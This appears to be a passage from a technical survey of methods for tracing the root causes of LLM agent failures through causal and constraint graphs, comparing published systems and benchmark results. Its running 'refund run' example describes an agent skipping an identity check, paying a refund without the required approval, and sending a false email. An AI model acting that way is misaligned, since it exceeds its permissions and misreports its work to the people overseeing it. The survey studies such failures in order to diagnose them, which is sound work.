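Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, sorts data arrows by the evidence behind them. An arrow is observed if the trace shows both steps using the same thing, as when a coding agent edits a file that it opened earlier. It is declared if developers added logging to capture reads and writes that the ordinary trace omits. It is inferred if it rests on an assumption. The weakest assumption is "full history", under which every step used every earlier step. A run of n steps then has

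n(n − 1)/2

arrows, or 28 for the refund run. Such a graph contains no information beyond the number of steps.

Even an observed arrow records "shared access to a resource, not proven reliance", in Zhao's words, and someone still has to choose a rule for placing it. For τ-bench, Zhao linked every database change to every earlier read, because the trace doesn't show which read the agent relied on. For coding and web agents, Zhao drew an arrow to each file or page access from the most recent earlier access to the same file or page.

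Zhao then tested whether these arrows help predict which runs fail, using 3,114 runs from six collections, all with observed arrows. A simple statistical model first received only the size of each run, measured by its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. It then also received four measures of the graph, such as the number of arrows per step and the length of the longest chain. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

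For comparison, Zhao built false graphs. In one kind, each step kept its number of incoming arrows, but the arrows came from different earlier steps. In another, each step had only one incoming arrow, from the step before it.

| Collection | Size only | Size and recovered arrows | Size and rewired arrows | Size and plain chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
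| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| τ²-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

The recovered arrows improved prediction on three collections, but the rewired arrows did about as well. After correction for multiple tests, there was no reliable difference between them on any collection. The plain chain beat the recovered graph on three of the six collections. The gain on SWE-agent also disappeared, going from +0.085 to −0.011, when Zhao kept runs of the same task from appearing in both the training and the test data.

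The arrows looked more useful when Zhao trained the model on five collections and tested it on the sixth. The graph measures alone beat chance on every held-out collection, while run size alone fell below chance on τ-bench and SWE-Gym. But with two other types of statistical model, the graph measures also fell below chance on some collections.

These results show that a graph can improve a score even when its arrows come from the wrong steps, so anyone evaluating a method that uses a graph should also try it with a rewired one. The recovered arrows may still be right, because two of the four measures depend only on how many arrows enter each step. The rewiring leaves that number unchanged, so the test could detect only part of any difference between the recovered and rewired graphs. The test also concerns whether a run fails, not which step caused the failure.

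### Searching backwards from the error

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) locates causes without a language model. It builds a graph with all three kinds of arrow, using variable names to find the data arrows. It then starts at the step where the error appeared and follows arrows backwards for up to ten rounds. Each round adds every step that has an arrow into a step from the previous round.

Suppose a backward search starts at step 6 of the refund run, follows only sequence and message arrows, and treats the customer as another agent. The first round adds steps 4 and 5, the second adds steps 1 and 3, and the third adds step 2. All five earlier steps are candidates, and the search has ruled out only steps 7 and 8, which came after the payment. An agent's sequence arrows connect all its actions, so a backward search that follows them will usually reach most of what came before the error.

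The choice therefore depends on how AgentTrace ranks the candidates. Each candidate gets the score

0.70 P + 0.20 S + 0.05 C + 0.03 F + 0.02 K.

P measures the step's position, and S measures its connections in the graph. C covers content, such as whether the text includes "error" or "maybe". F covers the flow between agents, such as a change of agent. K covers stated confidence. Wang chose the weights by trying many combinations on 50 separate runs.

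The main test used 550 synthetic runs of 8 to 15 steps, from ten fields including customer service and software development. For each one, Wang generated a correct run, planted an error at a known step and carried its effects into the later steps. In one run, the cause is the step in which a coding agent writes a single equals sign where Python needs two. A reviewer then approves the code, and the program fails with a syntax error.

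AgentTrace ranked the planted step first in 94.9% of runs, while a GPT-4 judge that read the whole trace named it in 68.5%. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run and the judge took 8.3. In 82 of its 173 wrong answers, the judge chose the step where the error appeared, although the prompt specified the earliest step that led to the error. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

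The graph's connections contributed much less than position did:

| Features used | Planted step ranked first |
|---|---|
| Position only | 87.3% |
| Connections only | 34.5% |
| Position and connections | 92.4% |
| All five groups | 94.9% |

In these graphs, 61% of the arrows are plain sequence arrows and only 12% are data arrows. Wang inserted 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6, and the rest later, which gives an advantage to methods that favour early steps.

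That advantage can't be the whole explanation, though. A rule that always named the same step would be right in at most 60% of runs, and AgentTrace also found 92.7% of the late errors. Something else about position must have distinguished the planted steps, but the published formula doesn't make clear what. P is the average of four numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1: the step's position counted from the start, its position counted from the end, its distance from the error, and its depth in the graph. The first two add up to a constant, so they can't affect the ranking. In a plain chain, distance and depth also add up to a constant if depth is counted from the start, so every step would have the same P. The 87.3% must come from branches in the synthetic graphs or from details of the program that the formula leaves out. Wang reports no test with rewired arrows, which might have settled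 the question.

Wang argues that position matters outside the test data too, because early planning and routing decisions shape everything that follows in many deployed systems. The failed coding runs described earlier give this some support, because the decisive error tended to come well before any visible trouble. But which positions to favor depends on the agent and on how the cause is defined. Weights tuned to early errors would do badly on the airline runs, where the label marked the point of giving up.

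### Having a language model draw the graph

Tracking variable names won't show that the note "delivered 15 days ago" depends on the order record, because the note doesn't name any variables. A language model can recognise that both passages concern the same delivery. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a system that uses a language model to build the graph and then search it.

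CHIEF first has a model divide the run into subtasks, giving it two worked examples retrieved from a library of 198 tasks with human solutions or explanations. The model then checks its subtasks against the log and revises any that don't match. For each agent in each subtask, CHIEF extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and got back.

The arrows connect subtasks, agents and individual steps. Arrows between steps record the exact output of the earlier step and the input of the later one. Arrows between agents or subtasks describe how a deviation in the first could have caused a visible problem in the second.

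The model next writes a "virtual oracle" for each subtask, which describes what success would have looked like, including the goal, the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the evidence the agent had to check and the criteria for accepting the result. CHIEF works backwards through the subtasks, comparing what happened in each with its oracle. Within each subtask that falls short, it looks for the agents that went wrong and then for the faulty steps.

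This produces a list of suspects, which CHIEF screens with four questions:

1. Did the step receive good inputs and still produce a bad result? If so, the error started there.
2. If the agents were stuck in a loop, did the planner keep repeating the same instruction, or did it try new ones that another agent failed to carry out?
3. If a bad value came from upstream, which step first turned good data into bad?
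4. Did a later step repair the mistake? If so, it drops out.

In the refund run, the payment at step 6 would fail the first question because the agent relied on a false delivery age. CHIEF would trace the "15 days" back to step 4, where the agent had the correct record but wrote the wrong number. This works only if the model listed the delivery date among the evidence to check. If its oracle required only that the agent open the order and the policy, steps 2 to 4 would look successful.

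In CHIEF's counterfactual screening, a model predicts what would have happened otherwise, without the agents being run again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can add false arrows and that these errors can affect the diagnosis. Deng and colleagues report the same weakness in DeFA, which combines arrows from the log's structure with arrows that a model infers from meaning. They expect missing or wrong arrows to matter most in long runs where the evidence is scattered.

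Using DeepSeek-V3.2, CHIEF named the labelled step in 45.6% of the shorter Who&When runs and 29.3% of the longer ones. Giving it the correct answer to the agents' task raised the first figure to 52.0% and left the second unchanged. Wang and colleagues also tested CHIEF with parts removed, again with the correct answer available:

| Version | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once prompt, no graph | 13.5% | 5.2% |
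| Graph only | 24.6% | 19.0% |
| Graph and backward search | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| Graph and screening | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Complete CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |

The graph alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement on the shorter runs. On the longer runs it accounts for more than half, but it also lowered the model's accuracy in naming the responsible agent from 50.0% to 37.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added detail overwhelmed a model that had no procedure for using it. The complete system processes about 55,000 tokens for each longer run, compared with about 22,000 for the all-at-once prompt.

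### Keeping anomalies, errors and failures apart

CHIEF has to separate the oddities worth following in a run from the rest. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the graph. In its system, CEG-Agent, an anomaly is a surface irregularity, such as a repeated tool call or long-winded reasoning. An error is a mistake in the process that contributed to the outcome, and a failure is the bad outcome itself. CEG-Agent keeps anomalies in the report but excludes them from causal chains.

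The refund payment would be a failure and the misreading would be an error. Every error must have a path to a failure, so if the unapproved payment is the only failure, the skipped identity check can count only as an anomaly. That name is misleading because skipping the check broke the rules, but the skipped check would correctly be left out of the explanation of the payment.

To build the graph, CEG-Agent first uses code to divide the trace into events, each consisting of a thought, an action and an observation. A language model then identifies the failures, usually one and at most three. It proposes errors, attaches each one to an event, and gives it a description and one of eight mechanisms, such as planning or execution. Finally, it draws the causal arrows and lists the anomalies.

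| Arrow | Connects | Who draws it |
|---|---|---|
| Next | One event to the following event | Code |
| Attached to | An error to its event | Code, after the model has chosen the event |
| Causes | One error to another | Language model |
| Amplifies | One error to another that it makes worse | Language model |
| Contributes to | An error to a failure | Language model |

A program then removes arrows that join the wrong kinds of node or lead to a node that doesn't exist, deletes duplicates, and restores any missing "next" and "attached to" arrows. It also works out each error's role from the arrows. For example, an error that the model called a root becomes "propagated" if a "causes" arrow leads to it from another error. For problems of meaning, such as the same event listed as both an anomaly and an error, a second prompt lets a model propose small edits in up to two rounds.

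These repairs are deterministic, but they only make the graph well formed. Suppose the model wrongly listed the missing identity check as an error and drew a "causes" arrow from it to the misreading. Both ends of the arrow would be listed as errors, so the program would accept the arrow, change the misreading from "root" to "propagated", and wrongly leave step 2 as the root.

Yang and colleagues tested CEG-Agent on CEG-Bench, a set of 100 failed traces from web research, customer service and coding. Language models also made the reference graphs. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted them, and the team kept only those that both Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted after repeated objections and revisions. On average, each graph shows 3.9 errors from the trace and 7.5 causal arrows.

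Yang and colleagues compared each version of CEG-Agent with a coding agent that used the same model and received the trace already divided into events. An error counts toward the exact score only if its event and mechanism are the same as in the reference. The relaxed score includes errors with similar descriptions, as well as matching anomalies and causal chains.

| Model | System | Relaxed score | Exact score | Exact match on "causes" and "amplifies" arrows |
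|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding agent | 49.6 | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | CEG-Agent | 51.6 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Coding agent | 32.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | CEG-Agent | 46.5 | 16.9 | 1.5 |

All scores are out of 100. CEG-Agent helped GPT-5.5 much more than Claude, but the exact scores in the last column are close to zero throughout. A system can describe roughly what went wrong and still fail to reproduce the links between errors. The exact scores are also low partly because every system gets a 0 on the fifteen traces whose reference graphs are empty, even when it correctly returns an empty graph. Those graphs are empty because the annotating models found no clear causal error.

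The reference graphs are also uncertain. Eight experts annotated the same 100 traces and discussed their disagreements until they had one graph per trace. The relaxed agreement between their graphs and the models' reference graphs was 71.5, but exact agreement on the arrows between errors was only 20.1. When Yang and colleagues scored the systems against the experts' graphs instead, CEG-Agent remained ahead with both models, but its exact match on those arrows was only 2.0 with Claude and 2.3 with GPT-5.5.

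A graph may be useful even if its details are debatable. Yang and colleagues let an agent retry the failed tasks with hints taken from the reference graphs. In the 36 customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 28 times with a generic request to try again, 29 times with a list of the errors made along the way, and 33 times with a description of the final failure. In the 29 web research tasks, it succeeded 2, 5 and 3 times, respectively. The description of the failure helped most in customer service and the list of errors helped most in research, though the samples are small.

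### Comparing other ways to draw the arrows

*GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) prompts agents to cite the earlier outputs they use, and turns each citation into an arrow in a graph. In one run described in the paper, an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2, agents at steps 6, 9 and 13 process it correctly, and an agent at step 18 notices a contradiction. The citations lead from step 18 back to step 2 without passing through every step in between. The arrows can be wrong, however, because agents may cite outputs they didn't use or leave out ones they did. If a finished log has no citations in a fixed format, another model has to infer them.

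*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label the relation between each pair of suspicious steps. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it or introduce a new error, or the earlier step may lead nowhere. These labels distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on. To avoid adopting the agents' assumptions, FALAT first describes how the task should have gone, without using the intermediate steps. A model then assesses whether correcting each of the top three suspicious steps would have restored the expected result, and compares the selected step with the two steps on either side.

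*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an arrow only if a model judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. In the refund run, the customer's confirmation was probably necessary for the payment, although it isn't why the payment was wrong. The false note wasn't strictly sufficient, since the agent also needed a request to act on. A strict reading of the rule would therefore leave out the arrow from the note, which matters most. The graph therefore depends heavily on how loosely the model applies "sufficient".

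The fourth system, from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent design the graph for each run. The agent groups steps into nodes and draws an arrow only where a later node reused something from an earlier one in a way connected with the failure. It labels each arrow with what the later node inherited and what went wrong as a result. A program checks that the graph is connected, has no cycles, and has one starting node and one end node. A second agent then follows the arrows backwards and moves the blame to an earlier node only if it can confirm the link in the original log.

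The table gives the best results on Who&When without the correct answer to the agents' task, except for DCFA, which uses that answer.

| Method | How it makes arrows | How it tests a suspect | Step accuracy, shorter / longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | Model links subtasks, agents and steps | Model looks for the source and for later repairs | 45.6% / 29.3% |
| GraphTracer | Agents' citations of earlier outputs | A trained 8-billion-parameter model, with simulated corrections in its training data | 44.4% / 28.0% |
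| FALAT | Model assigns one of six labels to each pair of suspects | Model judges whether a correction would restore the result | 46.0% / 29.1% |
| DCFA | Model requires necessity and sufficiency | Model simulates the outcome of corrected steps | Reported gain of up to 8.27% over the best earlier method |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Agent links reused work connected with the failure | Second agent follows arrows back and checks the log | 55.2% / 29.3% |

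These numbers don't rank the methods reliably, because each group used different models. FALAT's two figures also come from different models, MiniMax 2.5 for the shorter runs and DeepSeek V3.2 for the longer ones. AgentTrace's 94.9% doesn't belong in the table because it comes from synthetic runs, and neither do the CEG-Agent scores, because they measure the similarity of whole graphs.

Repeating a published method can also give very different results. CHIEF's developers reported at least 45.6% on the shorter runs and 29.3% on the longer ones. Rafi and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek V3.2, the model it was designed around, and got 30.0% and 10.3%. Bakish and colleagues ran the released code with Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and got 45.2% and 19.0%. Settings, prompts or the handling of the model's answers could explain the gap, but nobody has identified the reason. The gap is larger than most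 of the differences between methods in the table.

On the longer runs, all four measured results are between 28.0% and 29.3%, or about 16 to 17 of the 58 runs. A2P, which guides the model's reasoning with a prompt and uses no graph, also reached 29.3% on these runs with GPT-4o. So there is no evidence here that graphs have raised the best achievable accuracy.

The shorter runs give a clearer picture of what a graph adds, because Bakish and colleagues changed the presentation of the trace while keeping the model fixed. With Opus 5, the number of correct answers in 125 runs was:

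| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 58 |
| Log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together | 61 |
| The grouped log with summaries and influence arrows | 65 |
| Adaptive graph, read in a single call | 63 |
| Adaptive graph, with an agent that follows arrows and consults the log | 69 |

The grouping in the second row needs no language model and adds no information. It made little difference for Opus 5, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 19.8% to 45.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4%. With the complete adaptive system, these two models reached 53.2% and 54.0%, so most of their improvement over the raw log came from a better layout, much as numbering the steps helped GPT-4o. Comparing a graph method only with a raw log makes it easy to attribute that gain to the graph's arrows. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the grouped log alone almost equals CHIEF's reported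 45.6%.

FALAT's own tests suggest the same. Using GPT-5.4 Mini, FALAT found the right step in 42.0% of the shorter runs and 22.2% of the longer ones. Without the labels on the arrows, these figures fell to 37.3% and 18.8%. They fell more, to 31.7% and 17.2%, without the summaries of the run at several levels of detail.

### What an arrow in the refund run shows

The table below shows a step graph of the refund run, assuming the log is complete. It leaves out the sequence arrows, which connect each of the agent's actions to the next.

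| Arrow | What could pass along it | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Which order the customer means | Observed if the request contains the order number, otherwise inferred |
| 2 → 4 | The delivery date | Inferred: the note doesn't name its source |
| 2 → 6 | The order number and price | Observed: both tool calls concern the same order |
| 3 → 6 | The rule about refunds after 30 days | Inferred |
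| 4 → 6 | "Delivered 15 days ago" | Inferred |
| 5 → 6 | The customer's confirmation | Inferred: a message arrow shows receipt, not use |
| 3 → 7 | The policy that the email refers to | Inferred |
| 4 → 7 | "Delivered 15 days ago" | Inferred |
| 6 → 7 | The refund that the email reports | Inferred |

A search that starts at the payment and uses only observed arrows goes straight to step 2. It misses the mistake, which is the note at step 4, because writing a note neither reads nor changes an order. With the inferred arrows included, the search reaches step 4, but it also reaches every other earlier step (1, 2, 3 and 5).

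Better logging would help with some of these arrows. If the agent had to record the source of every date it wrote down, we wouldn't have to infer the arrow from step 2 to step 4. But that record wouldn't establish that the agent relied on the false date when it paid.

An agent can pay for different reasons in two runs with identical logs. In the first run, it pays because its note gives a recent delivery date. In the second, it pays because the customer has confirmed, and would have paid whatever date the note gave. Both runs have the same arrow from step 4 to step 6, but correcting the note would prevent the payment only in the first. The arrow shows that the note was available to the agent when it paid, and so could have influenced the payment. To find out whether it caused the payment, someone has to change the note and let the agent continue.

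A missing arrow can be stronger evidence than a present one, because a step can't have caused the failure if no path connects it to the failure and the graph contains every route by which information could travel. Few step graphs contain every route. A graph with only observed arrows is incomplete, as the missing route through step 4 shows, and a model that draws arrows may overlook some. The full-history graph includes every route between recorded steps, but it rules out only the steps after the failure.

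A graph whose nodes are whole steps also can't separate two things the agent did in the same step. At step 2, the agent opened the order and skipped the identity check. The payment at step 6 used the order number and the price, so the arrow from step 2 to step 6 belongs in the graph, but nothing about the payment depended on the skipped check. The graph also has no node for the approval that the agent never requested, even though that omission made the payment violate R3.

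## Linking violations in a graph and tracing them to the root

Each node in a constraint graph is a violation rather than a whole step, so the skipped identity check and the missing approval in the refund run are separate nodes.

Each node records a constraint, the step that broke it and the evidence, like an entry in AgentRx's log. An arrow runs from one violation to a later one if the action that broke the second constraint used the faulty value behind the first, either directly or through values copied or worked out from it. A root is a violation with no arrow leading into it.

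The faulty value is the one that would have been different if the agent had satisfied the constraint at that step. For R2 it is the note "delivered 15 days ago", for R3 the payment, and for R4 the email. For R1 it is, less obviously, the customer's status. If the agent had verified the customer's identity, only the status would have changed, from "not verified" to "verified", and the order record would have been the same.

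A guard and an assertion don't contain this information, so whoever writes a constraint has to add a third part that specifies the faulty value. If the writer chose the order record as R1's faulty value, all the later violations would descend from R1, and step 2 would look like the origin of the unapproved refund.

### Finding the roots

The algorithm needs the violations, the values that each step produced, and the sources of each value, meaning the earlier values that went into it. The sources are data arrows between values instead of whole steps, and they are as hard to recover from a log as the arrows of a step graph. The program goes through the run once and labels each value with the violations behind it:

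```
for each step, in order:
    for each value x that the step produced:
        inherited = all labels on the sources of x
        own = violations at this step whose faulty value is x
        draw an arrow from each violation in inherited to each in own
        label x with inherited and own
roots = violations that no arrow enters
```

Drawing every arrow takes time proportional to at most n + km + k², where n is the number of values, m the number of links between values and their sources, and k the number of violations. To find only the roots, the program can instead mark whether each value has a violation behind it, which reduces the time to n + m + k.

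On the refund run, the program produces the following labels.

| Step | Value | Sources | Inherited labels | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's request | | None | |
| 2 | Identity status: not verified | | None | R1, a root |
| 2 | Order record: $40, 45 days | Request | None | |
| 3 | Refund policy | | None | |
| 4 | Note: 15 days | Order record | None | R2, a root |
| 5 | Customer's confirmation | | None | |
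| 6 | Payment | Order record, policy, note, confirmation | R2 | R3 |
| 7 | Email | Policy, note, payment | R2, R3 | R4 |

Arrows run from R2 to both R3 and R4, and another runs from R3 to R4 because the email reports the payment. To explain the unapproved refund, an investigator starts at R3 and follows the arrows back to the only root above it, R2, so the cause is step 4. R1 is also a root, but it isn't connected to the others and needs its own repair. The false email, the kind of symptom that misled AgentRx's judge, can't be a root because it inherits two labels.

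In a step graph, searching back from the payment for the earliest violation would instead identify step 2 as the cause, because the note at step 4 used the order record opened at step 2. The constraint graph has no path from the payment back to step 2, because the record was correct.

The constraint graph also helps when one mistake breaks several rules, the problem that Sharma and colleagues left open. If an email breaks ten rules about wording, all ten violations share the same faulty value, so a program can report them as one.

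The same trace, verdicts, faulty values and sources always produce the same arrows and roots, but the diagnosis can be wrong if any of those inputs is wrong. In the refund run, the link from the note to the payment is inferred. Without that link, R3 would inherit nothing and become a root, and the program would name step 6 every time instead of step 4.

The graph also doesn't show what a missing action would have prevented. The refund run assumes a genuine customer. If the customer had been an impostor, an identity check would have failed, and an agent that followed the rules would have stopped at step 2 and paid nothing. R1 would still be unconnected in the graph, because the arrows follow values that later steps used, and the skipped check produced no result for them to use. For rules meant to halt a run, someone has to work out separately what the agent would have done if it had followed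 them.

### How many violations follow one error

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how violations accumulate in 83 failed banking runs from τ-bench, all by Qwen3.7-max. The benchmark lists the tool calls a correct run must contain, so a program can check which ones the agent got wrong or left out. At least one check failed in 78 of the runs. The first failed check came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and 26 steps before it in one run. On average, 3.2 further checks failed after the first.

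Zhao and colleagues treat the first failed check as the root error and the later ones as its effects. But their average includes every later failure, including any unrelated to the first. In the refund run, this method would label R1 the root error and count the three later violations as its effects, although R1 led to none of them. The first error therefore led to at most 3.2 further failures on average.

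One of their cases does form a clear chain. A customer wants to deposit a $25 check and then close an account. The agent leaves the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit fails, and it can't close the account while the deposit is outstanding. A constraint graph would have the missing amount as its root and the failed closure as a descendant of that root. When the agent diagnosed its own run, it blamed the account information and repeated the same faulty call.

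AgentTether looks for such origins in a step graph. Each node records the agent's context, reasoning, action and result for one decision. Arrows connect consecutive nodes, and other links connect nodes that share something, such as a record or an error message. Two detectors then look for unusual nodes. The first was trained on 21,143 successful runs, mostly of coding and terminal tasks, to recognise normal steps. The second compares each node with the rest of the same run. A language model receives the most suspicious parts and evidence of the failed outcome, then reasons backwards along the links to identify the root cause. The system needs no labelled failures, but its answer is a model's judgement and may vary.

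Before the language model gave its answer, the suspicious parts contained the first failed check in 56 of the 78 runs. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large those parts were, since a selection that covered the whole run would always contain the right step. The detectors' most suspicious node was a median of 5.5 nodes from the first failed check, only slightly closer than the 6.0 nodes for a simple rule that favours the latest error.

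The repairs were more successful. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent up to three more attempts at each failed task in retail, airline and banking.

| Help given before each new attempt | All tasks repaired (of 123) | Banking tasks repaired (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 22 |
| The evaluator's assessment of the outcome | 48 | 17 |
| The agent's own reflection on its failure | 55 | 22 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 74 | 39 |
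| AgentTether's diagnosis, with reminders during the run | 85 | 49 |

The reminders helped because agents gradually stopped following the advice. Almost all complied at first, but by the thirteenth tool call fewer than half had kept to all of it. A second model, GPT-5.4, also benefited from diagnosis. It repaired about 60% of its failed banking tasks with a diagnosis and 17% without any help.

Removing the detector trained on successful runs lowered the total from 85 repairs to 57, close to the 53 achieved with no help. Finding the right part of the trace therefore seems to matter. But this comparison kept the links between steps, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the diagnosis found the root. In the refund run, advice to get approval for late refunds might prevent the next unapproved payment without correcting the misreading.

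### What exists and what is new

No published system appears to link the verdicts on an agent's constraints in this way, although most of the parts exist. AgentRx records violations with evidence but does not link them, and AgentTether links steps.

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, come close to combining the two. Their traces record where information came from and the verdict on each constraint, which they call a contract. They also propose measuring how often an unsupported claim becomes an assumption in a later step, which is the kind of link a constraint graph needs. However, their framework locates a problem by reporting the first step that violates a contract, which is step 2 in the refund run. They have not yet reported an experiment.

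*SIRCA* (2026) builds a graph from negative feedback in the trace and tests possible causes without running the agent again. Fixed rules convert the log into steps, for example by pairing each tool call with the next unmatched result, and a language model does part of the later reasoning. This approach needs a complaint or an error to start from, and the refund run has neither.

The closest related work, *AeroTherm-GPT* (2026), is a language model system for designing thermal protection, such as spacecraft heat shields. It uses a "constraint dependency graph" to decide which violations to repair first. Repairing violations from a flat checklist took 2.43 rounds on average. Following the order of the graph took 1.58, and also weighting violations by severity took 1.38. These results support the idea that repairing upstream violations first saves work. But a dependency between two constraints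 shows only that breaking one *can* lead to breaking the other. If an agent misstated the age of one order and made a late payment on another, breaking R2 would not have led to breaking R3. Only the values in the trace can show whether one violation led to the other.

The remaining part is the rule that connects two verdicts through a faulty value. Nobody has measured how often the roots it produces match the steps human annotators choose.

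### Blame and contracts

Engineers faced this question before language models existed. When a system built from different suppliers' parts has an accident, they may need to know which part is to blame. They can give each component a contract that describes its correct behaviour, and find the components that broke theirs, but some of those components may not have contributed to the accident. *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* set out an early framework for this problem. Gössler and Le Métayer later developed the approach in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (2015), where they ask "what would have been the outcome if component C had behaved correctly?" If the accident would not have happened, the component's failure contributed to it.

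*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with the film *Flight*. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff have not replaced a worn part. Similarly, the skipped identity check in the refund run broke a rule but did not cause the failure.

Usually only one recording of the accident exists, so the analysis has to construct the alternative run from the contracts. An early version of the method replaced the suspected component's behaviour and kept the recorded behaviour of every component that had worked correctly. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2013) objected in *Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis* that this ignores how the other components would react to the change, and gave an example in which the method blames the wrong component.

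In their example, a controller sends one signal towards a surgical laser and another towards a ventilator. Each signal passes through two relays, and the first relay on each line reverses it. The safety requirement concerns only the laser line. Correcting the faulty ventilator relay would change the signal that reaches the next relay, but the early method requires that signal to stay as recorded, so no corrected run is possible. The method counts a component as a cause if the accident disappears in *every* corrected run, which is trivially true when there are none. It therefore counts the ventilator relay as a cause, although that relay had no connection to the accident.

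*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) describes a similar problem. In its example, three processes take turns using a resource, and two of them start too early, but only one of the early starts causes a clash. If that process's timing is corrected but the resource's record is left unchanged, the two records disagree about when the process used the resource, so the resulting history could never have occurred. Gössler and Aştefănoaei therefore keep only the beginning of each component's record that could also have occurred without the suspected fault, then consider every continuation that the specifications allow.

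Wang and colleagues let the other components react. A correct component whose input changes may do anything its contract allows, while a faulty component that is not under suspicion repeats its recorded output. Let A be a set of suspected components, T(A) the set of possible runs after correcting them, and C(A) the runs in T(A) without the accident. Then

p(A) = |C(A)| / |T(A)|,

and A is a culprit if p(A) = 1. If a smaller set within A is also a culprit, the blame goes to the smaller set.

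In the refund run, each step is a component and the violation of R3 is the accident. The contract for step 4 is R2. The contract for step 6 allows the agent to pay without approval only if its note gives an age of at most 30 days. The agent kept that contract, because the note gave an age of 15 days. Correcting step 4 changes the age in the note to 45 days, so the contract for step 6 forbids the payment and p = 1. Correcting only step 2 leaves the age in the note at 15 days, so the agent still pays and p = 0. Like the constraint graph, the method attributes the violation to step 4 and not to step 2.

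The answer depends on how the contract for step 6 treats the note. If R3 were that contract, step 6 would be faulty, because R3 uses the date in the order record. Correcting only step 4 would then change nothing, because the method assumes that a faulty component repeats its recorded output, and the method would identify step 6 as the cause. It also assumes that a correct component follows its contract after the change. That is reasonable for a relay, but a language model with the right date in its notes might still make the payment.

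In *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu distinguish between a component whose correction would have prevented the failure and one whose fault would have produced it even if everything else had worked. In their example, three components share an energy supply with a limit of 31 units per step. One may use 12 units but takes 20. Another should then cut its own use to compensate but doesn't, and the total reaches 33. Correcting either component would have kept the total under the limit, so neither fault alone was enough to exceed it. A constraint graph would show the overuse as the root and the failure to compensate as its descendant. This helps someone looking for the origin of the failure, but someone who wants a dependable safeguard may care more about the second fault.

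### When a constraint is missing

Suppose the shop had never written R2. The agent would make the same mistakes, but the list would contain only R1, R3 and R4. With no violation above it, R3 would become a root, and the program would name step 6. The output would look just as definite. The shop might add a barrier to payments and never learn that its agent misreads dates.

Wang and colleagues show the same effect in a simpler version of their medical system. The controller and the laser unit both fail, so the laser and the ventilator are on together, which could start a fire. Correcting either failure would have prevented this, so the analysis identifies both as causes. If the controller's contract mistakenly allowed the signals that the controller sent, the controller would no longer count as faulty, and the analysis would identify only the laser unit.

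The contracts of the components must together guarantee the requirement on the whole system, and a program can test whether they do. In the refund run, the contract for step 6 allows a payment when the note gives an age of at most 30 days, while R3 depends on the record. Without R2, nothing guarantees that the note matches the record, so the test fails and reveals the gap. The test is useless if the contract for step 6 is just R3, because R3 trivially guarantees itself.

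A precaution that takes less work is to list, for each root, the sources that no constraint covers. With R2 missing, the payment's four sources are two tool results, a message from the customer and the agent's note. The report would list the note because no rule checks it, and a reader would then know to compare it with the order record.

A false alarm has the opposite effect from a missing constraint. If a judge wrongly marked the policy text at step 3 as a misquotation, the payment would inherit that label, and R3 would appear to have a second root. If the log lacks the order record, R2 is undecided, and so is the root. The output should then say that the root is step 4 if the agent misread the date, and step 6 if no earlier violation is found.

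### Two errors behind one failure

Several roots can lead to the same violation, and the graph doesn't show how they combine. Suppose the agent also wrote down the wrong time limit for refunds without approval, and a sixth rule required this figure to match the policy. The delivery was actually 45 days ago, and the actual limit is 30 days. The agent pays without approval whenever the delivery age in its notes is within the limit in its notes.

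| Agent's notes | If only the age is corrected | If only the limit is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age 15, limit 60 | Pays, because 45 is within 60 | Pays, because 15 is within 30 |
| Age 35, limit 40 | Doesn't pay, because 45 exceeds 40 | Doesn't pay, because 35 exceeds 30 |

In the first row, either error is enough to cause the unapproved payment, so correcting only one does not prevent it. In the second row, the payment requires both errors, so correcting either one prevents it. The constraint graph is the same in both cases, with two roots that each have an arrow to R3.

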